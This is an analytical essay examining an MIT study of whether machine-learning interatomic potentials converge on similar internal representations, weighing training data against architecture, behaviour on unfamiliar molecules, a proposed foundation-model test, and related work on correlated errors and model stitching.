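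Accuracy and alignment were more closely related on real photographs. Umar and Laio trained pairs of image classifiers on separate parts of CIFAR-10, a standard set of small pictures in ten categories. Each part had between 100 and 25,000 pictures, some of them deliberately mislabelled. Networks trained on fewer wrong labels aligned better, and alignment was lowest near the point where errors peaked.

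*Local Intrinsic Dimension of Representations Predicts Alignment and Generalization* (2026) compares AI models with one another and with recordings of human brain activity. It also reports that alignment between models rose steadily with how well they generalised, both within groups of models and with a reference model. The within-group result matters more for the MIT study because it doesn't depend on choosing one model as the standard.

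The linear formula also suggests an unremarkable reason for the MIT trend. DFT is deterministic, so its energies contain little random noise. When α is above 1 and the noise approaches zero, ρ approaches 1, and two copies of one network trained on separate samples of the same data become alike because both have found the same rule. MLIPs are far more complicated than the linear case, and they differ in design and data. But a group with enough computing power could run the same experiment on them by training pairs of models with one architecture on separate samples of OMat24, repeating this with larger samples, and checking whether alignment within the pairs rises as the error falls.

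## Whether training data or architecture matters more

The models in the MIT study differ in both architecture and the source of their training data, whereas Umar and Laio kept both the same when they trained one network twice. *Universally Converging Representations of Matter Across Scientific Foundation Models* reports that on familiar inputs, here materials from OMat24, models sharing a dataset are more alike than models sharing an architecture.

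The researchers make the claim in the two conference abstracts without limiting it to familiar inputs. In the 49-model abstract, they call the training dataset, "rather than architecture", the dominant factor, and the wording in the other is almost the same.

If training data strongly affects how similar models' representations are, models "trained on different data" should agree less than The Decoder's headline suggests.

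### From similarity scores to a tree

The researchers summarised their scores in a tree like those biologists draw for species, with similar models on neighbouring branches. They started from the table of CKNNA scores, *C*, and turned each model's row into proportions:

*p*ᵢ(*j*) = *C*ᵢⱼ / Σₖ *C*ᵢₖ

This profile describes how model *i*'s similarity is spread over all the models, including itself. To compare two profiles *p* and *q*, the researchers used the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is 0 for identical profiles and 1 for profiles with no overlap. With *m* as the average of *p* and *q*,

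JSD(*p*, *q*) = ½ Σₖ *p*ₖ log₂(*p*ₖ/*m*ₖ) + ½ Σₖ *q*ₖ log₂(*q*ₖ/*m*ₖ)

The distance between two models, *D*ᵢⱼ, is the square root of this. (The published formula also includes a profile for each column, but CKNNA is symmetric, so the columns add nothing.)

Suppose there are two architectures, X and Y, each trained on datasets 1 and 2, with these invented scores:

| | X1 | X2 | Y1 | Y2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
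| X1 | 1 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| X2 | 0.3 | 1 | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| Y1 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 1 | 0.3 |
| Y2 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 1 |

X1's row adds up to 2.1, so its profile is (0.48, 0.14, 0.29, 0.10). The distances are 0.20 for models that share a dataset, 0.46 for models that share an architecture, and 0.48 for models that share neither.

Neighbour joining, a method biologists have used since 1987, turns the distances into a tree. For every pair among *M* models, one calculates

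*Q*ᵢⱼ = (*M* − 2)*D*ᵢⱼ − Σₖ *D*ᵢₖ − Σₖ *D*ⱼₖ

and joins the pair with the lowest value. Subtracting the sums favours pairs that are close to each other but far from everything else. A branching point then replaces the pair, at a distance of (*D*ᵢₖ + *D*ⱼₖ − *D*ᵢⱼ)/2 from any other model *k*, and the procedure repeats until only two items are left. In the example, *Q* is −1.88 for models that share a dataset, −1.38 for models that share an architecture and −1.32 for the rest. X1 therefore joins Y1, and X2 joins Y2.

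In the finished tree, X1 is 0.47 from both X2 and Y2, so the tree no longer shows that X1 is more similar to X2, which shares its architecture. Once X1 is paired with Y1, it can't also be paired with X2, so a tree can hide a weaker influence completely. The distances also depend on which other models are in the collection, because every model contributes to every profile. If the researchers had included twenty string models instead of four, the distances between MLIPs would have changed too.

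### Where MACE-OFF falls

The researchers say the tree groups models by architecture and training dataset, as expected, with one notable exception. MACE-OFF, trained on small organic molecules, is far from nearly all the MLIPs trained on materials, including MACE-MP, whose architecture is very similar. Two coordinate-based architectures, apparently including MACE-OFF, are closer to the string models than to the other MLIPs. The researchers take this as a sign that training data has more influence than architecture.

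According to the figure's caption, the tree groups models by dataset, equivariance and architecture, "in that order". Equivariance, the property that predicted forces rotate with the molecule, is often part of a model's architecture, so the caption ranks one aspect of architecture above the rest. The text compares data only with architecture as a whole. The researchers give no measurements of how strongly each factor groups the models.

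The choice of inputs also matters. The tree includes string models, so the researchers almost certainly built it from QM9, the dataset that supplies both strings and coordinates. QM9 contains small organic molecules, which resemble the training data of MACE-OFF but not that of MACE-MP, which was trained on crystals. The distance between the two MACE models is therefore not a clean test for inputs that resemble both models' training data or for inputs that resemble neither's.

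### eSEN and EquiformerV2

The main example for familiar inputs compares two MLIP architectures, eSEN and EquiformerV2 (EqV2). On OMat24 structures, eSEN models trained on OMat24 were more similar to EqV2 models trained on OMat24 than to eSEN models trained on MPTrj. The researchers say the general pattern holds for "vastly different architectures", but this is the only example in the paper's text, and they give no numbers for it.

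These two architectures, eSEN and EqV2, are closely related. *Learning Smooth and Expressive Interatomic Potentials for Physical Property Prediction* (Fu, Wood and colleagues, 2025) describes eSEN's overall layout as similar to that of Equiformer, the predecessor of EqV2. eSEN's normalization and one of its processing layers also come from Equiformer. The two models do differ, since eSEN calculates forces from the energy while EqV2 predicts them directly, and EqV2 has an intermediate step on a grid that eSEN avoids. But replacing either with a string model or an Orb model would be a much bigger change.

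OMat24 has over 70 times as many structures as MPTrj, which has about 1.6 million. The example therefore compares a moderate change in architecture with a large change in data, so data could easily have the larger effect here even if architecture mattered more in general.

The test structures also bias the comparison in favour of data. They come from OMat24, which two of the models were trained on, and they are less like the training data of the third, an eSEN model trained on MPTrj. The sAlex structures, which are near equilibrium, would be a fairer test. The researchers published a matrix for those too, but didn't use it to compare data with architecture.

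### The order reverses on unfamiliar inputs

On OMol25, whose large molecules are unlike anything most of the MLIPs were trained on, the researchers found that models no longer grouped by training dataset but by architecture. They also concluded that the models lose important information about these molecules. They do not mention the change in grouping in any of their three abstracts.

A plausible explanation is that training makes a model match its data but puts few constraints on its behaviour elsewhere. Suppose we fit a curve between 0 and 1, first with a network made of straight-line pieces and then with a sum of sine waves. Both can match the curve closely in that range, but beyond it the network continues in a straight line while the sine waves repeat. A second network of the same kind, trained on a different curve, would also continue in a straight line.

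The evidence for the reversal is weaker than the explanation for it. The grouping on OMol25 relies on CKNNA, a similarity metric the researchers avoided for unfamiliar inputs when they plotted accuracy against similarity on QM9.

The QM9 results don't fully fit the reversal either. The researchers call QM9 out-of-distribution too, but they report that models trained on the same dataset almost always learned identical information about it, unlike many models trained on different datasets. The models therefore group by training data on QM9 but by architecture on OMol25. This may be because QM9's small molecules at rest are less unfamiliar than OMol25's larger and more distorted ones, but the researchers did not measure how far each dataset is from the training data.

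### Orb V3 and learned symmetry

Orb V3 is an MLIP family without built-in rotational symmetry. Rhodes, Vandenhaute and colleagues (2025), in *Orb-v3*, introduced a training penalty called equigrad that encourages the conservative versions to learn the symmetry instead. The penalty increases if a tiny rotation of the molecule would change the predicted energy:

*R* = exp(*G* − *G*ᵀ)  penalty ∝ ‖∂*E*/∂*G*‖² at *G* = 0

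*G* is a 3 × 3 table of numbers. When they are all 0, *R* leaves the molecule unchanged, and small changes to *G* rotate it slightly. Conservative models already calculate derivatives of the energy to obtain forces, so the penalty requires no extra computation. On 103 test crystals, the penalty reduced the variation in predicted energy under random rotations about fivefold.

The MIT researchers found that the conservative Orb V3 models aligned strongly with MACE and EqV2, which have the symmetry built in, while the direct versions aligned weakly. They attribute this to the equigrad penalty, which only the conservative versions have. But the conservative versions also differ in calculating forces from energy. In the second conference abstract, the researchers linked the alignment to conservative outputs and didn't mention equigrad. Comparing the released models can't show which explanation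 is right.

Rhodes and colleagues trained an Orb V3 model, presumably a conservative one, without the equigrad penalty to measure the penalty's effect. It predicted thermal conductivity about as accurately as the version with the penalty when the calculation used no shortcuts based on symmetry. The errors were 0.222 without the penalty and 0.232 with it. When the calculation used such shortcuts, the errors were 0.868 without the penalty and 0.365 with it. Comparing the representations of these two models with those of MACE would isolate the effect of the penalty.

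Whichever explanation is right, this similarity comes from how developers trained the model and calculated its forces, not from its dataset or built-in symmetry. According to *Efficient Machine Learning Interatomic Potentials* (2026), a review of the field, the PET architecture also lacks built-in symmetry, but developers can teach it approximate symmetry by adding rotated copies of the training structures to its data. A model can therefore get symmetry from its architecture, its training penalty or its data, so comparing only data and architecture leaves out the training penalty.

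The MIT study's list of models labels the conservative Orb V3 embeddings "equivariant", the same label it gives some MACE embeddings, which obscures the difference between symmetry that a model learned and symmetry that its designers built in. When the researchers write that the tree groups models by equivariance, they may be counting both.

### What "dataset" includes

Changing the dataset usually changes several things at once, including which structures a model learns from, how many there are, and how researchers calculated their energies. For example, *Open Materials 2024 (OMat24) Inorganic Materials Dataset and Models* (2024) reports that OMat24 and the Materials Project, the source of MPTrj, use different pseudopotentials (simplified substitutes for an atom's inner electrons) for many elements, including iron, cobalt and sulfur. An eSEN model trained on OMat24 therefore learns slightly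 different energies from one trained on MPTrj, even for the same crystal.

Models listed under the same dataset can also have learned from different data. The Orb V3 models listed under OMat24 were trained only on the simulated-motion portion, roughly half of the dataset, because Rhodes and colleagues found that the artificially distorted structures harmed performance on some unfamiliar molecules. The direct versions listed under MPTrj and sAlex were trained to match the predictions of a conservative Orb V3 model instead of the original DFT values.

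Chorna, Tisi and colleagues (2025), in *Comparing the latent features of universal machine-learning interatomic potentials*, came closer to changing one thing at a time. They tested how well one model's representation of each atom could predict another's. The global version of their test fits a single linear map, *P*, from one model's embeddings, *x*, to the other's, *x*′, and measures the error on *n* atoms left out of the fit:

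global error = √( Σᵢ ‖*x*′ᵢ − *Px*ᵢ‖² / *n* )

They scaled the embeddings so that an error of 0 means perfect prediction and an error of 1 is about as good as always guessing the average. The square of the error is roughly the share of the variation that the map fails to predict. A local version fits a separate map around each atom and can follow curved relationships.

| What differs | Models compared | Global error | Local error |
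|---|---|---|---|
| Architecture, data and training | MACE-MP, PET-MAD, DPA-3.1, UMA Small | 0.66 | 0.37 |
| Data | Four MACE models | 0.31 | 0.12 |
| Training procedure | Two MACE models trained on OMat24 | About 0.33 | Below 0.10 |
| Predicted property | Two PET models trained on one dataset | 0.56 and 0.68 | 0.28 and 0.39 |

Among the four MACE models trained on different data, one model's embeddings predicted all but about 10% of the variation in another's. When the architecture and training also differed, about 44% remained unpredicted. This suggests that data alone explains a minor part of the differences between MLIPs, contrary to the MIT researchers' emphasis on data. But the comparison is incomplete because it doesn't include different architectures trained in the same way on the same data.

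The two MACE models trained on OMat24 differed about as much on the global measure as those trained on different datasets. One of the two has several output branches for different kinds of calculation and went through an extra stage of training. Some of the apparent effect of data might therefore come from ordinary differences in training.

Two of the four MACE datasets, both called MatPES, differ only in the version of DFT used to calculate the energies. Chorna and colleagues found that errors between the models trained on these two datasets were comparable to those between the other MACE models. The method of calculating energies may therefore matter as much as the choice of structures. The predicted property had an even larger effect. One PET model learned energies and forces, while the other learned the density of states, which describes how many electron states a material has at each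 energy. The two models had nearly identical architectures and were trained on structures from the same dataset, but their representations were about as different as those of unrelated MLIPs.

Chorna and colleagues also compared the materials and organic versions of MACE on organic structures. MACE-MP's embeddings predicted MACE-OFF's almost perfectly, with a global error of 0.02, while the error in the other direction was 0.36. This is compatible with the large distance between the two models in the MIT tree, because a linear map can stretch a direction in which MACE-MP's embeddings hardly vary to match one in which MACE-OFF's vary a lot. CKNNA doesn't allow such stretching. MACE-MP appears to have learned what MACE-OFF learned about these molecules and more, but to arrange the molecules differently.

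### A design that would separate the factors

To separate factors that vary together in existing models, researchers could train every architecture on every dataset. With three architectures, three datasets and two training runs for each combination, they would have 18 models and 153 pairs:

| What the two models share | Pairs |
|---|---|
| Architecture and dataset | 9 |
| Dataset only | 36 |
| Architecture only | 36 |
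| Neither | 72 |

The effect of data would be the average similarity of pairs that share only a dataset, minus the average for pairs that share neither dataset nor architecture. The effect of architecture would be calculated the same way, using pairs that share only an architecture. In the invented example with X and Y, the effects are 0.6 − 0.2 = 0.4 for data and 0.3 − 0.2 = 0.1 for architecture. The nine pairs of repeated runs would show how much similarity to expect when only the random starting point differs.

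The datasets should be equal in size, which could mean drawing about 1.6 million structures from OMat24 to match MPTrj. To separate the effect of the structures from that of the DFT labels, researchers could calculate the energies of the same structures with two versions of DFT, as in MatPES. They would then test all 18 models on structures similar to those in every model's training data, and on structures unlike any in the training data.

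The MIT study already contains part of such a design, with eSEN and small EqV2 models trained on MPTrj, on OMat24, and on a mixture of those two and sAlex. All six models have 30 or 31 million parameters. Three pairs of them share only a dataset, six share only an architecture, and six share neither. The researchers could report the average for each group from scores they already have, although the mixture overlaps with the other two datasets and the study has no repeated runs.

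Fu and colleagues also trained a set of smaller models, eSEN and eight variants of it, on both MPTrj and the organic dataset behind MACE-OFF. Each variant had a change such as direct force prediction or a limit on neighbours. They compared the models' accuracy and energy conservation but not their representations. Measuring how similar the 18 networks' representations are would show how much specific design choices matter compared with switching the training data from crystals to organic molecules.

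### Evidence from vision models

In *Characterizing universal object representations across vision models* (2026), Mahner, Lam and colleagues compared 162 vision models on 22,248 photographs of objects. They broke down each model's table of similarities between photographs into 50 dimensions, each a list of weights over the photographs. One dimension might give high weights to animals and another to food. They paired each dimension with its best match in every other model, allowing it only one partner per model, and averaged how well the pairs matched. After they corrected for chance, this universality score ranged from almost 0 to 0.54. Repeated runs on the same model gave a median ceiling of 0.84.

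Neither architecture nor training data explained which models had more universal dimensions. Among 64 models trained on the same photographs for the same task, architecture had no statistically significant effect on universality. Six models trained on a standard image collection had about the same universality scores as six trained on a much larger version. Seven models that shared an architecture but were each trained on a different web-scale dataset had scores closer together than random groups of seven models.

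The training task had a clearer effect. Among 23 networks with the same architecture and training images, the type of task accounted for about 60% of the variation in universality. Networks that learned to recognise objects or scenes scored highest. The task also made a difference between Chorna and colleagues' two PET models, which had the same architecture and training data.

These results don't contradict the MIT finding, because universality and pairwise similarity can give different answers. Suppose ten models of one architecture have a similarity of 0.6 with each other and 0.2 with ten models of another architecture, which are also 0.6 alike among themselves. Every model then has the same average similarity to the other 19:

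(9 × 0.6 + 10 × 0.2) / 19 ≈ 0.39

Architecture would have no effect on this average, but it would completely determine which models are most alike.

Studies that compare vision models in pairs do find such groups. In *The Triangle of Similarity* (2026), architectural family best predicted how similar two models were. Transformers, which compare all parts of an image with one another, formed one group, and convolutional networks, which scan the image with small filters, formed another. This held even on unfamiliar images, as in the MIT results for OMol25. But *Comparing and Integrating Different Notions of Representational Correspondence in Neural Systems* (2025) combined several similarity measures and found that all the models trained without labels formed a single group, which included both architectures.

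The measured effect of training data also depends on how much the datasets differ. Mahner and colleagues' seven web-scale datasets probably contain many of the same kinds of picture, which would make any effect of data hard to detect. In a separate test of four models that differed only in their training images, the one trained only on faces had a universality of 0.056, compared with 0.102 to 0.106 for those trained on varied objects. The MLIP datasets range from crystals to organic molecules, so a larger effect of data there would not be surprising.

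In *Disentangling the Factors of Convergence between Brains and Computer Vision Models* (2025), Raugel, Szafraniec and colleagues at Meta and the École Normale Supérieure in Paris trained versions of DINOv3, a vision model that learns without labels, and tested how well the models' representations predicted human brain activity. Three versions had the same architecture and learned from 10 million images each, but one was trained on everyday photographs, one on satellite images and one on microscope images of cells. All three became more brain-like during training, but the one trained on everyday photographs ended up the most brain-like. Because only the type of image differed, this is much better evidence that training data causes a difference than a comparison of existing models would be.

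Model size also had an effect. Among four networks trained on the same 1.7 billion photographs, the average correlation between predicted and measured brain activity rose from 0.096 in the smallest, with 21 million parameters, to 0.107 in the largest, with 1.1 billion. But human vision develops on scenes much like those in everyday photographs, so a model trained on satellite images might represent such images very well and still match brain activity less closely. Raugel and colleagues used only the DINOv3 family, so they could measure the effect of size but not compare fundamentally different architectures.

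## Agreement on inputs unlike the training data

A high similarity score doesn't show that either model is accurate, because the two may have learned the same chemistry or both may have missed the same part of it. *Universally Converging Representations of Matter Across Scientific Foundation Models* describes two ways in which models fail, only one of which causes them to disagree.

On crystals from OMat24, which resemble what most of the MLIPs learned from, the less accurate models had little in common with one another. Each arranged the structures in its own way, and the researchers say these models had settled into separate "local sub-optima". On the large molecules of OMol25, almost all the models performed poorly, yet their representations contained nearly the same information. The researchers conclude that the models all lack features needed to describe such molecules. (This is also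 the dataset on which models grouped by architecture instead of training data.)

### The two patterns in numbers

Both patterns appear in scatter plots of information imbalance, Δ, where each point is a pair of models. When Δ is near 0 in both directions, the two models have the same information, and when it is near 1 in both, their information is unrelated. The points for OMol25 cluster in the corner near 0, while those for OMat24 spread towards the corner near 1. The researchers print no values, so the ones below are invented to illustrate the difference.

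| | Δ(*f* → *g*) | Δ(*g* → *f*) | Average rank in one model of the other's nearest neighbour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two weak models, familiar crystals | 0.80 | 0.80 | 20,000th of 49,999 |
| Two typical models, unfamiliar molecules | 0.01 | 0.01 | 250th of 49,999 |

Low values in both directions can't show that the shared information is incomplete, because two perfect models would also produce them. The claim that it is incomplete depends on the models' poor performance, for which the researchers offer less evidence. They plot the energy errors of one Orb V3 model on 150,000 structures from each dataset, and the errors are larger for OMol25. Some of that gap may arise because OMol25's energies were calculated with a different version of DFT from the one used in the model's training data. The researchers don't say whether they corrected for this.

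According to the preprint's abstract, the models "collapse onto a low-information representation". But the intrinsic dimension is about the same for OMol25 as for OMat24, so it doesn't show a collapse. The embeddings of the unfamiliar molecules could still vary in ways that have little to do with energy, but the researchers would need another test to show this.

UMA could provide one, because it was trained on OMol25 and these molecules resemble its training data. If the other MLIPs lack information about these molecules, neighbours in UMA should predict neighbours in the other models much better than the reverse. A result such as Δ(UMA → Orb) = 0.1 and Δ(Orb → UMA) = 0.6 would support the claim, while 0.01 in both directions would count against it. The researchers must have calculated these values for their plots, but they don't report them separately.

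UMA uses different settings for crystals and molecules, which also complicates comparisons of the two datasets. Chorna and colleagues found that UMA's representations differ much more between settings than those of other models built to handle several datasets. A change in how well UMA agrees with the study's other models could therefore come from the change of setting as well as from the inputs.

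### Less alike locally, more alike overall

By CKNNA, a local measure, models agreed more on the familiar crystals than on the unfamiliar molecules. Distance correlation and information imbalance, which the researchers treat as global measures, gave the opposite result.

Both can be true. Suppose the 50,000 molecules fall into 100 groups of 500 according to size and composition. Two models place the groups identically but arrange the molecules within each group at random. A molecule's nearest neighbour in one model is then a random member of the same group in the other, with an average rank of 250. This gives

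Δ = 2 × 250 / 50,000 = 0.01

but the models have only 25/499, or about 5%, of their 25 nearest neighbours in common.

Now suppose two models of crystals agree on all 25 neighbours for one crystal in five. For the other crystals, the nearest neighbour in one model has a random rank in the other. The average rank is 0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × 25,000, or about 20,000, so Δ is 0.80. Yet these models share about 20% of their neighbours, four times as many as the models of molecules do. Information imbalance hardly rises when a neighbour moves from rank 1 to rank 250, whereas CKNNA leaves that neighbour out of the calculation.

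In the 49-model version of *Universally Converging Representations of Matter Across Scientific Foundation Models*, the researchers write that models align more strongly on out-of-distribution inputs. They write the same about materials models in the other conference abstract. Neither abstract names the measures behind this claim. In the preprint, the researchers limit the claim to global alignment and add that a true foundation model should agree more with other good models on familiar inputs than on unfamiliar ones.

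Composition, which the study doesn't control for, may account for part of the global agreement, because it varies enormously among OMol25's structures.

Results from other fields also suggest that agreement on unfamiliar inputs isn't a general property of neural networks. Bangachev and colleagues argue that one can hardly expect non-trivial alignment on inputs far from anything the models have learned. Kapoor, Srivastava and Khosla (2025), in *Bridging Critical Gaps in Convergent Learning*, tested this on image classifiers. They trained networks of the same design from different random starting points and compared them on 17 sets of images unlike the training photographs. They rotated one network's embeddings to fit the other's as well as possible and then measured the correlation, so theirs is also a global measure.

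On unfamiliar images, the networks' early layers agreed about as well as on ordinary photographs, but their later layers agreed less. Agreement in the later layers was strongest on the image sets that the networks classified most accurately, so it was a rough guide to accuracy even on these images. The MIT researchers report the opposite for molecules. One possible reason is that an MLIP can sort even a strange molecule by its elements, while a photograph has no such labels.

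### A test for foundation models

The MIT researchers propose that a model should count as a foundation model for a kind of matter only if it is both accurate and closely aligned with other accurate models. They reason that accuracy alone can't distinguish a model that generalises from one that has merely adapted to its own data. They set no threshold for either accuracy or alignment.

"Only if" makes alignment a necessary condition, so alignment alone shouldn't qualify a model as foundational. The researchers nonetheless call UMA one of the most foundational models for materials because other models become more similar to it as they improve.

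The test works badly when otherwise accurate models make the same errors, as some MLIPs did. *Overcoming systematic softening in universal machine learning interatomic potentials by fine-tuning* (2024) found that M3GNet, CHGNet and MACE-MP-0 all underestimated energies and forces for surfaces, defects, migrating ions and other high-energy arrangements. Because their training data consisted mostly of structures close to equilibrium, the energy they predicted rose too slowly as atoms moved away from their resting positions.

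A bond that behaves like a spring shows why such an error is easy to miss. Take a stiffness of 30 eV per square ångström and a model that makes it 20% too low:

| Stretch | True energy | Model's energy | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 Å | 0.0375 eV | 0.0300 eV | 0.0075 eV |
| 0.50 Å | 3.75 eV | 3.00 eV | 0.75 eV |

If the benchmark contained only slightly stretched bonds, a group of models with this fault would look accurate. If their representations were also similar, they would all pass the proposed test. Adding more models trained on the same kind of data would only make the consensus look stronger.

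According to *Open Materials 2024 (OMat24) Inorganic Materials Dataset and Models*, models trained only on OMat24, which contains many distorted structures, had less of this softening in energies, forces and vibration frequencies, whatever their architecture. Some of the softening returned after further training on structures nearer equilibrium.

A model's blind spot can also carry over to a new model fine-tuned on its simulations. *Bias in Universal Machine-Learned Interatomic Potentials and its Effects on Fine-Tuning* (2026) describes using MACE-MP-0b, a version of the same MACE model, to simulate a liquid unlike anything in its training data. The simulations kept the bonds between oxygen and hydrogen too close to their resting lengths. When the researchers fine-tuned the model only on configurations from those simulations, the new model produced chemical reactions that don't exist.

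The proposed test could also wrongly reject an accurate model whose representations differ from the others'. If somebody had trained an MLIP on strongly distorted structures while every other model still suffered from softening, that model would have been about as accurate as the rest on a benchmark of structures near equilibrium. Its representations might well have differed, because it had learned to separate arrangements that the others treated as nearly the same. The test would then have classed it as overfitted, the explanation the researchers favour for MACE-OFF, even though it was the only model that had avoided the common error. Weak alignment is a good reason to test an accurate model on more varied structures, but researchers should judge the model by the results of those tests.

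A copy of the leading model, by contrast, would pass easily. It has the same accuracy as the original and a similarity of 1 to it, yet it provides no independent evidence that the original is right. Copies also make the original look better. Suppose four independently developed models are equally accurate and each has a similarity of 0.4 to the other three. If six copies of one of them join the collection, that model's average similarity to the others becomes

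(3 × 0.4 + 6 × 1) / 9 = 0.8

while the three models without copies stay at 0.4.

A serious comparison is unlikely to include exact copies of a model, but closely related models are common. Chorna and colleagues found that a fine-tuned model's representations retain a strong bias from the original training, so models fine-tuned from the same leading model may remain close to it. The MIT researchers recommend distillation, which trains a small model to imitate a large one, so high similarity would be intended there too. The test would be more informative if it compared each model only with accurate models from other groups, trained on different data.

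### Why the researchers blame the data

The MIT researchers conclude that current materials models are limited by their data and are not yet foundational by the researchers' own standard. The Decoder reported this conclusion alongside the finding of convergence. The researchers argue that a representation can't be universal if it depends so much on the training set for familiar materials and loses so much information about unfamiliar molecules. They call for training data that cover structures both at and far from equilibrium and a wider range of chemistry, as UMA's training data do.

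The study contains no experiment in which a model improved after training on more varied data, so it can't establish that data is the main obstacle. The results on softening are better evidence, since several architectures improved when the training data changed. But those results concern distorted versions of fairly familiar materials, which is a smaller change than moving from crystals to large molecules.

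More recent work confirms the weakness but does not settle its cause. *Benchmarking Compositional Generalisation for Machine Learning Interatomic Potentials* (2026) introduced tasks in which a model trains on the simulated motion of some molecules and then predicts the motion of others. The researchers chose the training molecules so that a good model should, in principle, be able to handle the new ones. Foundation models fine-tuned on these tasks did not do meaningfully better than models trained from scratch. This supports the verdict that such models are not yet foundational. It also suggests that their broad training so far helps little with new molecules, so the kind of data may matter more than the amount.

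Developers are nevertheless broadening the training data. *Expanding Universal Machine Learning Interatomic Potentials to 97 Elements Towards Nuclear Applications* (2026) presents MACE-Osaka26, a single model for crystals, organic molecules and compounds of heavy elements. Its average energy error on test crystals was 29.3 meV per atom, down from 33.7 for its predecessor, and the improvement on organic molecules was larger. But the test crystals and molecules came from the same collections as the training data, and the heavy-element set was too small for a separate test set. The results show that one model can cover several kinds of matter when trained on all of them, which is easier than handling a kind absent from its training data.

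### Shared wrong answers in language models

In *Evaluating Large Language Models in Scientific Discovery*, Song, Lu and colleagues (2025) found that strong language models also make the same mistakes on hard scientific questions. They used a benchmark called SDE, which has 1,125 questions based on research projects in biology, chemistry, materials science and physics. They compared GPT-5, Grok 4, DeepSeek R1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, then leading models from four companies. In chemistry and physics, the scores of every pair of models correlated above 0.8 across research tasks. All four models made the same mistake on 4 of 22 questions about synthesising metal–organic frameworks, a class of porous crystals. If each model had independently missed a third of those questions, all four would have missed the same question only 22 × (1/3)⁴ ≈ 0.3 times on average.

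Song and colleagues suggest that similar training data causes the overlap, but they didn't test this, and some questions may be hard for any model. They collected the 86 questions on which the leading models did worst. GPT-5 Pro, a version that cost 12 times as much to run, correctly answered nine that every other model got wrong, so any answer to those nine that matched another model's would have been wrong.

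Song and colleagues' results show that agreement among accurate models is weak evidence of a correct answer when the models' errors are related. They don't show that the models represent chemistry alike, because the study compared answers, not internal representations. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) also found related errors in much larger collections of models, including one of 349. When both models in a pair were wrong, they often gave the same answer, and more often if both were accurate overall.

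A majority vote among models doesn't remove such errors. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) tested 15 models on legal questions and found that, when models failed a question, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote was right on 84.3% of the questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. At least one model was right on 98.4%, so on about 14% of the questions the models that answered correctly were outvoted.

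## Whether one model can use another's representations

Agreement between models is weak evidence that they are right, but it might be useful in practice. If two models arrange molecules in the same way, researchers may be able to run part of one model on the other's embeddings, or apply a tool built for one to the other. A high similarity score doesn't guarantee that either will work.

Suppose model A places a molecule at (3, 4), and its readout predicts a property by doubling the first number and adding the second, which gives 10. Model B has the same arrangement of molecules rotated by a quarter-turn, so the same molecule is at (−4, 3). All distances between molecules are the same in both models, so CKA and distance correlation are both 1. But if A's readout receives B's numbers, it predicts 2 × (−4) + 3 = −5. Getting the right answer requires finding the rotation and undoing it. With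 real models, researchers must also check whether a rotation is enough to align the two sets of representations.

*Universally Converging Representations of Matter Across Scientific Foundation Models* reports how similar models' representations are, but doesn't test whether one model can use another's. Two other groups have studied how MLIPs' embeddings map onto one another, and researchers working on language models have gone further by putting one model's internal representations into another.

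### Describing atoms by landmarks

In *Platonic representation of foundation machine learning interatomic potentials* (2025), Li and Walsh of Imperial College London looked for a common description of atoms in seven MLIPs. *Nature Machine Intelligence* published the work in 2026. The models were four MACE models, a SevenNet model (another architecture with built-in symmetry) and two Orb V3 models, one conservative and one direct. Li and Walsh extracted each model's embeddings of about 283,000 individual atoms.

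Their method describes each atom by its similarity to a fixed set of landmark atoms, called anchors:

*z* = [cos(*e*, *a*₁), cos(*e*, *a*₂), …, cos(*e*, *a*₁₀₀)]

Here *e* is a model's embedding of the atom, *a*₁ to *a*₁₀₀ are the same model's embeddings of 100 anchors, and cos is the cosine of the angle between two embeddings. The anchors are the same physical atoms for every model, so the tenth number in every list is the similarity to the tenth anchor, even if the original embeddings have different numbers of dimensions.

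In the example with A and B, suppose two anchors are at (1, 0) and (0, 1) in model A. The point (3, 4) has cosines of 0.6 and 0.8 with them. In model B, the anchors are rotated to (0, 1) and (−1, 0) and the point to (−4, 3), so the cosines are still 0.6 and 0.8. The method cancels out rotations and changes of scale, but not the stretching of a single axis.

In this common description, all seven models grouped chemically related elements. The halogens fluorine, chlorine, bromine and iodine, for instance, lay along a smooth path. A MACE network with random weights showed no such pattern, so it comes from training and not merely from the models receiving each atom's element as an input.

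The models agreed less on detail. After the best possible rotation, the MACE variants had overall similarity scores above 0.86 out of 1. But the neighbour score was below 0.38 for every pair of models, and near 0 between the Orb models and those with built-in symmetry. This score is the number of neighbours two lists share, divided by the number of distinct neighbours across both lists. Two lists of ten with five in common score 5/15, or 0.33, and a score of 0.38 means about 55% in common. Neighbour scores were higher for the original embeddings, so the anchor method loses some detail.

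To compare whole materials, Li and Walsh averaged the descriptions over atoms. For an oxide of sodium, manganese, cobalt and nickel, five of the other six models had a cosine similarity between 0.79 and 0.87 with the largest MACE model, and the sixth, the conservative Orb model, had 0.54. These values are hard to interpret without a chance level for comparison. Li and Walsh describe the anchor similarities as lying between 0 and 1, and two long lists of random numbers in that range have a cosine similarity of about 0.75.

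In a harder test, Li and Walsh took two crystal forms of titanium dioxide and subtracted one form's description from the other's. Both forms have the same composition, so the difference mainly reflects how the atoms are arranged. The cosine similarity between the largest MACE model's difference and those of the other models was only 0.14 to 0.47. This is a single pair of crystals, but the result supports the suspicion that much of the agreement between MLIPs comes from composition.

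Li and Walsh also report "zero-shot model stitching". In their version, no network runs on another network's embeddings. They described the reaction that forms barium titanate by subtracting the reactants from the product:

*z*(reaction) = *z*(BaTiO₃) − *z*(BaO) − *z*(TiO₂)

The researchers then combined the largest MACE model's representations of the reactants with another model's representation of the product, and compared the result with the same calculation done entirely in the MACE model. With the conservative Orb model, the cosine similarity was 0.82, which they found surprising. When Orb supplied both the reactants and the product, it was 0.48. The first figure is higher partly because both sides of that comparison contain the same MACE reactants. Some agreement would probably remain even if Orb had returned only zeros for the product.

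In Imperial's own announcement, *Imperial study finds AI models share a common "language" for materials*, Kakar writes that the method allows knowledge to pass between systems and could help researchers reuse existing models. The experiments support comparing models in this way, but reusing parts of them is still a proposal.

### Predicting one model's numbers from another's

Chorna and colleagues ran a harder test, measuring how well one MLIP's embedding of an atom predicts another's. For the four MLIPs that differed in both architecture and data, the average error (0 is perfect) was 0.66 with a single linear map and 0.37 with local maps.

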